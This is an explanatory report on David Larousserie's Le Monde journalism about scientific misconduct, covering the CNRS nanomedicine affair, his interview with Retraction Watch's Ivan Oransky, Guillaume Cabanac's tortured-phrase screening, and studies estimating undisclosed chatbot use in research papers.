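# David Larousserie's reporting on generative AI, scientific publishing and research integrity

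## Larousserie's work and his 2023 interview with the founder of Retraction Watch

David Larousserie is a science journalist at the French daily newspaper *Le Monde*. Part of his work is ordinary science reporting: Larousserie (2021) opened a supplement on quantum physics with a mock safety warning, borrowed from televised wrestling, not to try any of it at home. The other part concerns research misconduct, which means fabricating data, falsifying data or plagiarising, along with related breaches of research ethics, and the people who expose it. His articles on that subject include:

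- a May 2018 article on disputed images in papers by Catherine Jessus, then head of biology at the CNRS, France's national research organisation
- a December 2022 article on misconduct in a CNRS chemistry laboratory, with follow-ups in April 2023 and May 2025
- a July 2023 interview with Ivan Oransky, co-founder of the news site Retraction Watch
- an August 2023 portrait of Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who searches the literature for fake papers
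- a May 2026 article on researchers who buy a place among a paper's authors.

The interview and the portrait are the main sources for his work here. The chemistry articles are cited from extracts translated into English in For Better Science's *Good luck, Jolanda Spadavecchia!* (2025), a blog post openly hostile to the accused scientist. Only the title and date of the 2026 article are used, taken from the references in Larrouqué's *Les publications scientifiques à l'heure de l'IA*, a May 2026 interview with the publishing specialist David Rochefort.

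### How a paper enters the literature, and how it leaves

A researcher writes up a result and submits the manuscript to a journal. If the editor thinks it worth considering, other researchers assess it before the journal accepts it, a process called peer review. The reviewers check its quality, and may ask the authors to clarify points or fill gaps, or advise the editor to reject it. Rochefort told Larrouqué that reviewing takes a long time and does little for a reviewer's career. Some leading journals accept barely 5% of submissions, according to Vincent Larivière of the Université de Montréal, in a press extract that *science and society exam* (Tari, 2026) includes for students to analyse. Many journals are far less selective.

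Reviewers mostly judge what the authors chose to send. They rarely see the laboratory notebooks and almost never repeat the experiment, so a made-up curve that looks plausible can pass review.

Papers are still checked after publication, partly on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on them and report problems. A journal that accepts a complaint can publish a correction, which leaves the paper standing with, for example, a new figure. It can also publish a retraction, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. A retraction need not disgrace a scientist. Frances Arnold, who won the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, retracted a paper from *Science* in January 2020 because the result was not reproducible, and apologised for having been too busy to do her job properly. Still, people often dispute whether a paper should be corrected or retracted, and that question was at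 the centre of the affair Larousserie reported in December 2022.

### The CNRS chemistry laboratory

In early 2021 Raphaël Lévy, a physicist at Université Sorbonne Paris Nord, reported about twenty papers from a laboratory on his campus to the integrity officers of the CNRS and the university. The papers were about nanomedicine, and many dealt with gold nanoparticles meant to carry drugs. Jolanda Spadavecchia, a CNRS research director, was an author on every paper.

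According to the extracts of Larousserie's reporting published in For Better Science, the two integrity officers consulted experts and reported in May 2022. The university's president told staff that there had been real breaches of integrity, and that many papers needed correcting but none needed retracting. Journals began to act that summer. They published nine corrections, and one journal retracted a paper against its main author's wishes. Some colleagues blamed Lévy, the whistleblower, for going to the integrity officers before talking to the director responsible. Others thought he was settling scores, and the university changed his post. Spadavecchia spoke of harassment. In April 2023 Larousserie added that the university had spent months on a plagiarism charge against Lévy, over identical curves in two of his students' reports, before establishing that the students had done the same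 experiments in the same group.

The CNRS suspended Spadavecchia for one month. In February 2023 seventeen researchers, including Cabanac, objected publicly in *Open letter to CNRS* (Bishop, Murray, Bik and colleagues, 2023), which took Larousserie's article as its starting point. They wrote that figures from supposedly different experiments were identical, with new numbers pasted over the old ones on the axes. They granted that anyone can make a mistake, but argued that more than twenty papers with such problems had no innocent explanation. They wanted prompt investigations with published results, immediate retraction where errors were serious, repayment of grants spent on fraud, and protection for whistleblowers. In their view, institutions usually do less because they find it hard to believe that a colleague is dishonest, fear for their reputation and risk being sued.

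Antoine Petit, the head of the CNRS, replied that the signatories clearly did not know its procedures, and that it sought penalties proportionate to the fault within civil service rules. His integrity officer, Rémy Mosseri, told Dorothy Bishop, the Oxford psychologist who led the letter, that a link to PubPeer did not count as a formal allegation and that cases were confidential. Both points have some merit, and Bishop herself accepted that confidentiality matters before anyone has established the facts and that a formal threshold protects staff from malicious complaints. But most of her questions were general, such as how the CNRS decides between correction and retraction. Mosseri would answer only informally, though he promised a public document on the rules.

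The second inquiry largely vindicated the critics. Three specialists examined 27 papers, and CNRS's *Recommandations de la Commission d'enquête portant sur des travaux de recherche* (2025) recommends retracting 17 papers and upholds two earlier retractions. Journals had already corrected most of the 17, but several of the corrections were also flawed. New charts of particle sizes did not match the particles in the photographs. In some charts, one bar stood at 100% beside other bars, so the total exceeded 100%. One researcher admitted falsifying two spectra by erasing part of the trace.

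In May 2025 Larousserie reported that the CNRS had suspended Spadavecchia for two years, the heaviest penalty short of dismissal. Chemistry World reported that the suspension would start in September 2026, after a period of unpaid leave. One co-author, Luca De Stefano, had argued for correcting papers rather than retracting them. He was senior author of a paper that the journal *Nanotechnology* withdrew in March 2023, and he told Retraction Watch (*Journal pulls papers by embattled scientist at national research center in France*, 2023) that if a result can be replicated, the figure is only a mistake. Replication would show that the claim is true, but it would not explain how an image from one study came to illustrate another.

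Larousserie's article prompted the letter, as the signatories say in their first sentence. The link between the letter and the second inquiry is weaker. Chemistry World presents the inquiry as following from the letter, but Larousserie wrote that two people from outside the laboratory had filed new complaints that same February, and Bishop made her own formal request only at the end of March. The article probably helped bring about the second inquiry by making it awkward to leave the matter at a one-month suspension.

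### Lobry's case for investigative science journalism

*La fraude scientifique* (Lobry, 2024), by the Nice mathematician Claude Lobry, also began from the December 2022 article, but its main example is the older Jessus affair. In 2017 anonymous commenters on PubPeer accused Jessus and her co-authors of manipulating images in about ten papers. The images showed gels, in which molecules separate into dark bands, and the commenters said the authors had joined pieces of different gels without marking the joins. An anonymous commission set up by the CNRS and Sorbonne Université cleared Jessus in February 2018. It found some unmarked joins, but noted that journals had not explicitly forbidden them at the time and judged that they did not affect the science. A group of anonymous experts responded with a 45-page rebuttal, which Larousserie wrote about.

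In response, 503 scientists signed a letter attacking both the rebuttal and his article, which they called offensive and devoid of analysis. Lobry was willing to imagine that Jessus had been negligent at worst, but he was astonished that the signatories could trust one anonymous report and condemn another for being anonymous. He quotes Patrick Lemaire, a CNRS biologist who refused to sign and who called Larousserie one of the best science journalists in the written press, "and one of the only" ones. Tari reproduces Jessus's explanation, from the news site *Mediapart*, for staying out of the argument on PubPeer. She recoiled from debating with someone anonymous and thought any reply would invite new accusations.

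Lobry blames working conditions more than bad character. He argues that laboratory heads depend on one funding call after another and are constantly evaluated by numbers, so they cut corners to keep their teams going. They then defend whoever gets caught because they recognise themselves in that person, which is why he thinks outsiders have to investigate. He defines investigative journalism as reporting on how science is done rather than popularising its results, and guesses that perhaps ten people in France do it, certainly fewer than twenty. He wants public research budgets to pay for more of it.

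The chemistry affair supports him up to a point. One specialist spotted the duplicated graphs and others documented them, without needing a journalist. Larousserie made public how the institution had handled them, and Lévy's experience suggests that insiders could not have done this without some harm to themselves. The funding proposal is weaker, since reporters would depend on the budget of the people they cover. Lobry answers that the state already pays for bodies that oversee it. He also wondered, without offering evidence, whether Bishop's letter was a move to discredit the CNRS in international competition, but a year later the CNRS's own experts agreed with much of the letter.

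### What Oransky told Larousserie

Larousserie (2023), in *Les inconduites scientifiques sont bien plus communes qu'on veut bien l'admettre* ("Scientific misconduct is far more common than people care to admit"), put ten questions to Oransky, and the title is close to Oransky's own words. Oransky started Retraction Watch in 2010 with Adam Marcus, another journalist. Marcus had exposed a researcher who invented clinical trial data on a painkiller and later went to prison. The journals retracted the papers, but their explanations were wrong or incomplete, and the two men concluded that there were more such stories to tell. They also built a database of retractions, from which most of the interview's figures come:

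- about 41,000 retracted papers, against 13,000 in PubMed, the large index of biomedical research
- 519 of them involving France, of which 40% have only authors at French institutions; the United Kingdom has two and a half times as many
- a retraction rate of about 0.1% of the roughly three million papers published each year, and rising
- a delay of almost two years before a journal retracts
- misconduct as the reason for two thirds of retractions.

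The national totals don't measure how honest each country's research is. They aren't adjusted for how many papers each country publishes, and a country will look worse if its institutions pursue bad papers.

Falsification, fabrication and plagiarism are the most serious forms of misconduct behind the retractions. Oransky also described a newer way of manipulating peer review. Journals often let authors suggest reviewers, and some authors gave real names with false e-mail addresses, so the requests went to friends or possibly to the authors themselves. Paper mills, businesses that produce fake or poor papers and sell places on their author lists, are more recent still.

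### The 0.1% and the 2%

Oransky thinks the true rate of misconduct is much higher than the 0.1% retraction rate. One of his reasons is a 2009 study in which 2% of researchers admitted to cheating.

The 0.1% is a share of papers, while the 2% is the share of researchers who admitted to ever having cheated. Comparing them requires converting the share of researchers into a share of papers. If a fraction *p* of researchers have cheated, each in *c* papers, and a typical researcher appears on *n* papers with *k* authors each, then the share of bad papers is *p* × *c* × *k* / *n*, assuming one cheat per bad paper.

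As an illustration, suppose *p* is 2% and *n* is 50. If everyone publishes alone and each cheat spoils one paper, 0.04% of papers are bad, which is less than the retraction rate. With five authors per paper, the figure is 0.2%, or twice the retraction rate. If each cheat spoils ten of those five-author papers, it is 2%. The survey is therefore compatible with anything from almost no hidden misconduct to a great deal of it. Some respondents will also have lied, and some cheating never reaches print. The retraction rate also includes cases that have nothing to do with misconduct, which make up a third of retractions.

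Oransky's conclusion is probably right anyway, because he had a better argument, which is that publishers act slowly or not at all. When the findings came out in May 2025, four years after Lévy's complaint, journals had retracted three of the 19 papers that the CNRS's experts thought deserved retraction. More broadly, a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* estimated that only 25% of fraudulent papers are caught, according to an extract from the magazine *L'actualité* in Tari.

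The retraction rate has gone up since the interview. In May 2026, Rochefort gave Larrouqué a figure of 0.2%, double Oransky's. He cited no source, but the growth of the database makes the figure plausible. By May 2025 it held more than 59,000 entries, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025), about 18,000 more than 22 months earlier. That is nearly 10,000 new entries a year, or about 0.3% of three million papers a year and 0.2% of the five million that Rochefort says a wider count produces. These are upper estimates, because some of the new entries will be old retractions that the database had missed. Rochefort also said that the rate is a hundred times that of twenty years ago, which looks too high. It would mean a rate of 0.002% in about 2006, or roughly 30 retractions for every 1.5 million papers.

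Oransky thinks journals still retract too few papers, despite the rise. He titled an October 2025 talk "Retractions: On the Rise, But Not Enough", according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* that month.

### Why researchers cheat, and what might stop them

Oransky blames a perverse system for rewarding researchers. Careers depend on how many papers people publish and how often others cite them, and university rankings use the same counts, so people try to raise them. His example was an Indian dental school that climbed the rankings by publishing students' work in bulk, padded with references to the school's own papers. He was surprised by how easy this is. Rochefort explained to Larrouqué that publishers also have a strong reason to accept many papers under the author-pays model, in which a journal earns a fee for each one. Funders who want a "deliverable" from every project add to the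 pressure.

This argument is more persuasive about publication volume than about fraud. Nearly all researchers work under these incentives, and most, as far as anyone can tell, do not invent data. Bishop and colleagues instead emphasise institutions' mild response, which lets cheats go on competing with honest colleagues. The journalist Sylvestre Huet, who publicised their letter in France, complained that it neglected working conditions. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since rewards for volume make cheating attractive and a month's suspension is a light penalty for it.

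Oransky's remedies address both. He told Larousserie that he wants problems to be easier to report, for instance through PubPeer, on whose board he sits. He also wants heavier penalties, including loss of grants, repayment and even criminal sanctions, and a national body to impose them. Such a body would have removed an obvious difficulty in the chemistry affair, where the CNRS was judging its own employee. He would also have researchers share their data and code and register their experimental plans in advance. Above all, he would drop numerical indicators such as the impact factor, which rates a journal by how often others cite its papers. He admitted that he did not know what should replace them and suggested that people might simply read the papers, which would be of little help to a hiring committee with two hundred applicants.

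### Peer review and public trust

Larousserie asked why peer review fails to prevent all this. Oransky said he believes in the system and defends it, but that publishers and universities have oversold it. He argued that they fear admitting its weaknesses would destroy trust, and that this danger exists only because they told "lies" about how rigorous it is. He suspects that few journals publish their reviewers' reports because they know some are worthless. The chemistry papers support his point about overselling, since all of them passed a journal's checks, as did many of the later corrections.

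Asked whether the press should cover preprints, papers posted online before peer review, he replied that studies find few differences between a preprint and the version a journal later publishes. He said he would rather read a news story that includes outsiders' critical comments on a preprint than one about a peer-reviewed paper with no such comments.

Larousserie then asked whether reporting misconduct and slow retractions could damage science in the eyes of the public, an objection that his own work also invites. Oransky answered that it is always more dangerous to pretend that bad things do not happen. He conceded that propagandists use the material. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the American right cited his site's list of retracted papers as proof that science does not work, while promoting ivermectin, even though journals had retracted many of the papers supporting it. But he would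 not withhold something true because a propagandist might use it. He compared his job to investigating water quality, which is the only way to find out whether the water is safe to drink.

That is an argument from principle, and neither man offered any data on how such stories affect public trust. The 503 signatories of 2018 evidently thought the stories did harm, while Bishop and her colleagues blamed the misconduct itself and thought that playing it down made things worse.

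Larousserie's last question was about the volunteers who hunt for bad papers. Oransky was delighted with them and wanted them to have money and the kind of legal protection journalists have, because some face lawsuits and personal threats. He said the volunteers were doing publishers' quality control for them. A month later, Larousserie published his profile of one of these volunteers, Cabanac.

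## The portrait of Guillaume Cabanac and the search for tortured phrases

The portrait appeared in mid-August 2023 as the fifth of seven in a *Le Monde* summer series, "Chasseurs de fraude" ("Fraud hunters"). Larousserie opened it by comparing Cabanac to a happy Sisyphus, the man in Greek myth who must push a boulder uphill for ever. Cabanac, then 41 and a professor of computer science in Toulouse, searches thousands of scientific papers every day for the worst of them. Larousserie calls the task tedious and almost endless, but says it brings Cabanac pleasure and academic recognition. *Nature* put him among the ten people who shaped science in 2021, according to CNRS News' *Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science*, and since October 2022 he has held a chair at the Institut universitaire de France to work on "decontaminating" the literature.

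Cabanac's own words are more guarded than Larousserie's image. He said he is still scandalised by what he finds, but worries about how his work affects the public's view of science, a concern that Larousserie had also put to Oransky. He told Larousserie, "You have to say that most beaches are clean", but that some need cleaning. He said he was neither a white knight nor the thought police, and preferred to be called a detective or a depolluter. His remark about beaches is a claim about proportion, so it can be checked against his own figures.

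Cabanac works with other fraud detectives. In 2017 he began setting up discussion groups on Slack, and by 2023 they had about a hundred members, including some publishers' staff. "The detectives are getting organised!" he said, and he loves belonging to a community. His closest collaborators are two of the members, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov. Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, first interested him in the subject with a 2010 hoax, in which fake papers made a non-existent researcher, Ike Antcare, a star of his field. Magazinov, a Russian mathematician, hunts fraud as an amateur and contributes to For Better Science. Cabanac's students also help, since he uses his collection of bad papers to teach them about databases. Larousserie quotes no publisher or accused author, so the portrait gives only the detectives' side.

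### From a copied passage to a retraction

Cabanac's speciality is the tortured phrase, an odd substitute for an established technical term. Such phrases come from attempts to get round plagiarism software, which looks for strings of words that match earlier texts. The process runs like this:

1. Someone who wants to reuse a published passage puts it through a text spinner, a website that swaps words for synonyms. The spinner does not recognise technical terms, so "kidney failure" becomes "kidney disappointment" and "breast cancer" becomes "bosom peril".
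2. A reader notices the odd phrase and works out the original term. Anyone can suggest a phrase, and Cabanac's group also collects them from PubPeer. According to the Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the administrators add the ones least likely to cause false alarms.
3. The Problematic Paper Screener, the software that Cabanac built with Labbé and Magazinov, looks for the listed phrases in Dimensions, a database of about 130 million publications. Some searches also catch variants, by accepting the words anywhere within a five-word stretch.
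4. People read the papers it finds, judge whether they are problematic and report them on PubPeer. This is slow work. In October 2021, 1,344 of 2,088 suspect papers were still waiting for a human reader, according to Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2022), in *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*.
5. The publisher investigates and may retract. One publisher looked into two volumes of conference papers after the screener's hits and an anonymous tip, found systematic manipulation of the publication process, and retracted 350 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022).

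"Random forest" is a machine-learning method that combines the answers of many decision trees. In February 2021 *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal, published a paper on the logistics industry in which the term appeared as "arbitrary timberland". In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) traced the passage to the abstract of a paper on sorting Turkish tweets by business sector, which the logistics paper cited. The original gave accuracy rates of 89.97% for banking and 84.02% for football. The copy kept the numbers, which have no synonyms, but accuracy rate became "exactness rate", banking became "the financial area" and football became soccer. In a passage taken from a different abstract, CNN, short for convolutional neural network, became "Cable News Network". The three researchers reported the paper on PubPeer.

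### The 2021 study

The logistics paper was one of several they analysed in detail in the study that introduced the term. Another, on nursing after heart valve surgery, included a description of a water-leak detector's circuit. They chose the journal because it ranked first when they searched Dimensions for 30 tortured phrases in May 2021.

They then looked at 1,078 of its papers, going back to February 2018. The median time from submission to acceptance was 161 days in the 2018 to 2020 volumes and fell to 25 days in early 2021. Authors in mainland China had written 394 of the 404 papers accepted in under 30 days. Blocks of papers also had the same submission, revision and acceptance dates, give or take a day.

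The researchers suspected at first that a language model might be involved. They took the abstracts of 389 papers that the journal had accepted within 30 days and ran them through a detector for text written by GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. The detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a machine wrote it. For comparison they scored five control sets:

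| Abstracts | Number | Share scoring 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect papers, accepted in under 30 days | 389 | 81% |
| A: same journal, earlier and slower papers | 50 | 16% |
| B: well-edited mathematics journals, similar topics | 50 | 0% |
| C: set B, machine-translated into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
| D: a Chinese journal, machine-translated into English | 50 | 36% |
| E: Elsevier papers of 2021 in all fields | 139,236 | 3% |

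Four of the control sets are small, so the researchers calculated how far chance could have moved the results. For a sample of *N* abstracts, the share below any given score should be within ε of the true share, where ε = √(ln(2/α) / 2*N*) and α is the accepted risk of error. They set α at 1/120, which gives 95% confidence that all six samples are within their margins. The margin is 8.4 percentage points for 389 abstracts and 23.4 points for 50. The true figure is therefore at least 72% for the suspect papers and at most 60% for the translated Chinese abstracts.

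So the suspect abstracts were unusual, but GPT-2 did not necessarily write them. Set D shows that the detector often reacts to translated text, and nearly all the fast-tracked papers came from China, so translation probably explains part of the 81%. The detector is also unreliable on single passages. It gave a score of only 1.5% to a paragraph about football robots that referred to "dark coherent regulators". The researchers learned more from a simpler test, in which they typed ordinary technical terms into Spinbot, a free text spinner, and got the tortured phrases back.

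They estimated that the journal had accepted around 500 questionable papers. Elsevier soon published expressions of concern, which warn readers that a paper is in doubt, for six of the journal's special issues. By September 2026 the journal had retracted 388 of its 409 papers with tortured phrases, according to the Problematic Paper Screener's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles*. The paper on logistics was probably among those retracted.

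### How many papers there are

Larousserie reported that the screener had flagged more than 14,300 papers by early July 2023, using nine detectors. One detects tortured phrases. Others detect papers that rely on retracted work or that were generated by SCIgen, a joke program that writes nonsense computer science papers.

The latest count in the Problematic Paper Screener's table, from 21 September 2026, is 26,346 papers with tortured phrases from 50 publishers. Another 18 publishers would add a few hundred at most. Because this count covers tortured phrases alone, it is fairer to compare it with the 11,945 such papers that *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) reported for October 2023 than with Larousserie's figure. By that comparison, the count has more than doubled in three years. This does not mean that fraud has doubled, because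 the list of phrases grew from 276 entries in October 2021 to more than 8,000 by February 2026, and a longer list also finds more old papers.

Publishers have also begun to retract more of these papers. By early 2025 they had retracted about 2,900 of 18,582, or 16%, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025). By September 2026 the share was 35%. It ranges from 91% at the Public Library of Science to 0% at more than a dozen publishers, with Springer Nature at 25% and Taylor & Francis at 8%. Some low figures may only mean that a publisher failed to register its retractions.

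An engineering conference held in Ethiopia in January 2024 shows how long this can take. *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct in Proceedings*, by Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac, identified 260 nonsensical papers from the conference, with an average of 11 tortured phrases each. By February 2025 the publisher, IEEE, had put an expression of concern on 15 of them. By September 2026 it had retracted all 418 papers from the conference that the screener now flags. Another publisher, IOP Publishing, has retracted nearly 100 conference papers, including one that used "shrewd homes" for "smart homes", according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026).

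Larousserie wrote that at least five tortured phrases in a paper suggest that its author may have copied the text or had an algorithm generate it. Swart and colleagues also used a threshold of five, but included papers with fewer if a human reader had judged them problematic. CNRS News used a threshold of two, and reported that at least 98% of the papers above it were found on rereading to be plagiarism. By that measure, there were 416 suspect papers from 2018, 638 from 2019, 1,135 from 2020 and more than 1,500 from 2021.

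Dimensions indexed nearly six million papers from 2021, so 1,500 is about 0.025% of them, or one in 4,000. That is a quarter of the retraction rate that Oransky gave Larousserie. It is a minimum, and it covers only plagiarism disguised by a text spinner. The search misses spun papers if their odd phrases are not on the list, which had only 550 entries at the time, or if their authors corrected the spinner's mistakes. It also misses papers that present invented data in normal English, and it would miss the CNRS chemistry papers, where the problem was in the figures.

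Most beaches may well be clean, but this figure doesn't prove it. Cabanac asked CNRS News whether anyone would accept three crashes in every 10,000 flights. That comparison is a stretch, since a bad paper in an obscure conference volume may do no harm. His better argument is that papers build on one another. A related tool found errors in the genetic sequences of about 700 cancer papers, which other papers had cited more than 20,000 times.

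### False alarms and innocent causes

Some false alarms occur because the Dimensions search ignores punctuation and can read the end of one sentence and the start of the next as a tortured phrase. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the screener with a new program that reads the text of papers directly. Of the first 200 results they checked, 100 were correct, 48 were false alarms and 52 were misses. They attributed the false alarms to how the database handles special characters and figures and to faults in the screener's queries. The misses were caused by problems in the phrase list and because the new program skips figures, tables and references.

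Tortured phrases are harder to detect in the social sciences, because the vocabulary is less standardised. "Civil war" and "internal war" are both genuine terms. Clausse and colleagues therefore looked for abbreviations that no longer match their full names, such as "World Exchange Association (WTO)". They checked 5,048 hits from a German repository by hand, which added only five suspect documents. Most of the hits were false positives, often because an English name was followed by initials from another language, as in "National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS)".

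An honest author can also write an odd phrase. Cabanac told The Transmitter, in *publisher retracts autism paper after spotting tortured phrases*, that a single one may be coincidence or a sign of difficulty with English, but the autism paper had 25. Requiring several phrases is only a limited safeguard, because one bad translation could produce all of them. Translation would not explain the logistics paper, though, whose sentences and percentages match someone else's abstract. Such a match is much stronger evidence than odd phrases alone, but someone has to find the source first.

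Cabanac told Larousserie that he writes to authors and asks for books or papers that use their strange terms. According to Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*, authors often reply that the phrases already exist in the literature, a claim that becomes more accurate each time a journal accepts another paper containing them. Others say that rewording is useful for "minimizing direct textual matches with existing literature", which comes close to admitting that they disguised copied text.

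### Finding phrases that nobody has listed

The list depends on people noticing phrases, and it is public, so a careful cheat can check a manuscript against it. Martel and colleagues tried to find new phrases automatically with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers. Their program hides one word at a time and uses the model to estimate how probable that word is in its context. If one word in a noun phrase is very improbable, the program flags the whole phrase.

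The program found 87% of the tortured phrases in the test, but only 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured. It wrongly flagged "brain tumor" and missed "convoluted neural system". The results would be worse in ordinary use, because the test sentences came from a collection of spun text and spun papers are rare in the literature. When it judged words one at a time, the program wrongly flagged almost three in ten normal ones. The researchers accept that specialists would still have to check what it finds, so it serves to suggest additions to the list.

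Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, also used SciBERT, but tried to recover the original term too. They score a phrase by averaging the logarithms of its words' probabilities, and flag anything below −8. If the logarithms are natural, that threshold corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 3,000 per word. The program then searches for the document that the author probably copied, finds the closest sentence and picks the term nearest in meaning. In a test with 300 pairs of sentences, it restored 23.67% of terms, while a version without source documents restored none. The test supplied the right source each time, but a real investigator would have to find it. Even an occasional success would be valuable, because it would give the investigator the copied passage.

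*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes tests of SpinnerChief, a paid text spinner that replaced about 13% of words at its default setting and 19% at a stronger one. Plagiarism software does worse as more words change, but classifiers trained to recognise spun text did better at the stronger setting.

### The warning about large language models

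Near the end of the portrait, Larousserie warned that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, were showing all their potential for harm. Cabanac was already thinking about how to catch their misuse by testing how a suspect paper differs from other work in its field. Larousserie ended with the words "Sisyphus remains happy".

Searching for tortured phrases will probably miss fraudulent papers written with today's chatbots, which do not seem to produce them. In October 2025 the publisher Sage retracted a heart-imaging paper that used "cardiovascular breakdown" for "heart failure", and said in its notice that such phrases can indicate the use of a large language model. Cabanac objected that his group had reproduced the phrases with Spinbot but not with language models. The paper also dated from February 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Sage corrected its notice in January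 2026. Cabanac told Retraction Watch that language models might one day pick up the phrases from published papers that contain them.

Text spinners remained in use after ChatGPT arrived, as the 2024 conference in Ethiopia shows. But Bishop (2026), in *Acceleration of the arms race between fraudsters and honest researchers*, suspects tortured phrases are becoming rarer. A journal had asked her to review a paper that claimed to analyse data she had collected. The analysis was impossible because the information needed to link two of the datasets was not public, and the code did not run. Yet the paper asked an original question and reported believably messy results. She assumes AI wrote it, and wonders whether she would have noticed the fraud if the data had been someone else's.

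Cabanac's idea would need to rely on something other than odd wording to catch a paper like that. A language model writes by choosing probable words, so a test for improbable ones is unlikely to find much. Checking the references looks more promising. The works cited in Bishop's paper all existed, but many had little to do with the sentences that cited them. She notes that such fakes also tend to leave out the key work in their area, which a comparison with the references in other papers on the subject might reveal. Bishop is not confident that any automated screening will cope with the more sophisticated fakes.

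## Undisclosed chatbot text in papers and peer reviews

Larousserie warned about large language models in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out. Evidence of what has happened since comes from others, beginning with Cabanac.

On 9 August, days before the portrait appeared, the journal *Physica Scripta* published a paper on new solutions to a complicated equation. Its third page contained the words "Regenerate response", according to Fox News' *Teachers warned using ChatGPT is cheating*. This was the label of a ChatGPT button that users clicked to get a new answer. Cabanac noticed the label, and the authors admitted using ChatGPT to help draft the paper, Futurism reported.

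They had not declared this when they submitted the manuscript. According to UNIRIS, a service of the University of Lausanne, the journal's publisher, IOP Publishing, retracted the paper because of that omission. The offence was therefore undisclosed AI use rather than a mathematical error. Undisclosed AI use means using a chatbot to write a paper or a review without declaring it where the journal requires this. The label had also remained in the paper through about two months of peer review, according to Asia Business Daily's *Scientists Caught Copy-Pasting with ChatGPT*.

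Cabanac told Retraction Watch that by October he had reported more than 30 papers containing the same two-word button label (*Signs of undeclared ChatGPT use in papers mounting*, 2023). Nine others contained "As an AI language model, I". One paper with the label, about cleaning up polluted soil, cost 40 euros to read. He asked how the words had got past the co-authors, editors, referees, copy editors and typesetters.

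He calls such leftovers a "smoking gun", but they only expose careless authors, because anyone who deletes the label leaves nothing to search for. Searching for tortured phrases will not help either, because a chatbot, unlike a text spinner, reproduces established terms such as "heart failure" from its training text. But chatbots use some ordinary words more often than people do, a difference that is hard to see in one paper but visible across a million.

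### Excess words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) adapts a method from studies of Covid-19 deaths, which compared actual deaths with the number expected without a pandemic. The paper compares actual and expected word frequencies in 15.1 million English-language PubMed abstracts published between 2010 and 2024.

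The researchers calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They drew a straight line through the figures for 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024 to estimate the share expected without chatbots. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. "Delves" was much rarer, but appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected.

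Vocabulary changes every year, so the researchers ran the same test on earlier years. Between 2013 and 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. The pandemic produced 190 excess words in 2021, almost all related to its subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454, but almost all were stylistic, mostly verbs and adjectives, which a new disease or research topic would not explain.

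If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, then at least 5.2% of abstracts probably went through a chatbot. Counting abstracts that contain any of several words raises this minimum. A group of 291 rare style words gave 13.6%, and a separate group of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4%. The researchers took the average, 13.5%, which amounts to at least 200,000 papers a year. This figure is a minimum because a chatbot-edited abstract adds nothing to the excess if it contains none of the words, or if it would have contained one anyway.

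The minimum was about 5% for the United Kingdom and 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined, and 25% for the journal *Sensors*. The real differences may be smaller, since native English speakers may be better at noticing and removing words that chatbots overuse.

None of this evidence can show that a particular author used a chatbot. A later study by some of the same researchers found that the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%. Even with so large an excess, about two thirds of the abstracts containing the word would have contained it anyway.

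### Newer estimates

That later study is Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They argue that the older method falls far short of the true figure. Suppose a share *β* of papers had help from a chatbot. Let *h* be the share of human-written papers that contain a given marker word, and *c* the share of chatbot-assisted papers that contain it. The share of all papers containing it is then

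*q* = (1 − *β*) × *h* + *β* × *c*

which rearranges to *β* = (*q* − *h*) / (*c* − *h*). Nobody knows *c*, but it cannot be more than 1, so *β* must be at least (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). For "these", that gives 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, where the older method gives 17%. The researchers then look for a set of marker words so broad that nearly every chatbot-assisted paper should contain at least one. At that point *c* is close to 1, and they treat the minimum as an estimate of the true share. In simulations it came within two percentage points.

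They applied this to 1.19 million open-access papers. Two other studies of different fields, using somewhat different methods, also found steep rises. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) covers astronomy, and *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applies a rebuilt version of Holzwarth's estimator to abstracts in Korean.

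| Texts | 2024 | 2025 | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% (December 2025) |
| Biomedical papers, main text | 52% | 77% | 89% (December 2025) |
| Astronomy papers | 20% | 54% | 87% (first half of 2026) |
| Korean journal abstracts | – | 42% | 72% (2026) |

Much of the jump from 13.5% to 31% for 2024 comes from the better method, though the two sets of abstracts also differ. The growth since then appears to be real. The weakest point is the expected share, because a projection from the years up to 2022 becomes less reliable each year. Some people may pick up words common in chatbot text without using a chatbot, while others now avoid those words. In the astronomy study, a different assumption about how word use was already changing could add 26 points to the 2025 figure. But Holzwarth and colleagues point out that over 70% of researchers in a mid-2025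 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used language models for writing, which is close to their own estimate.

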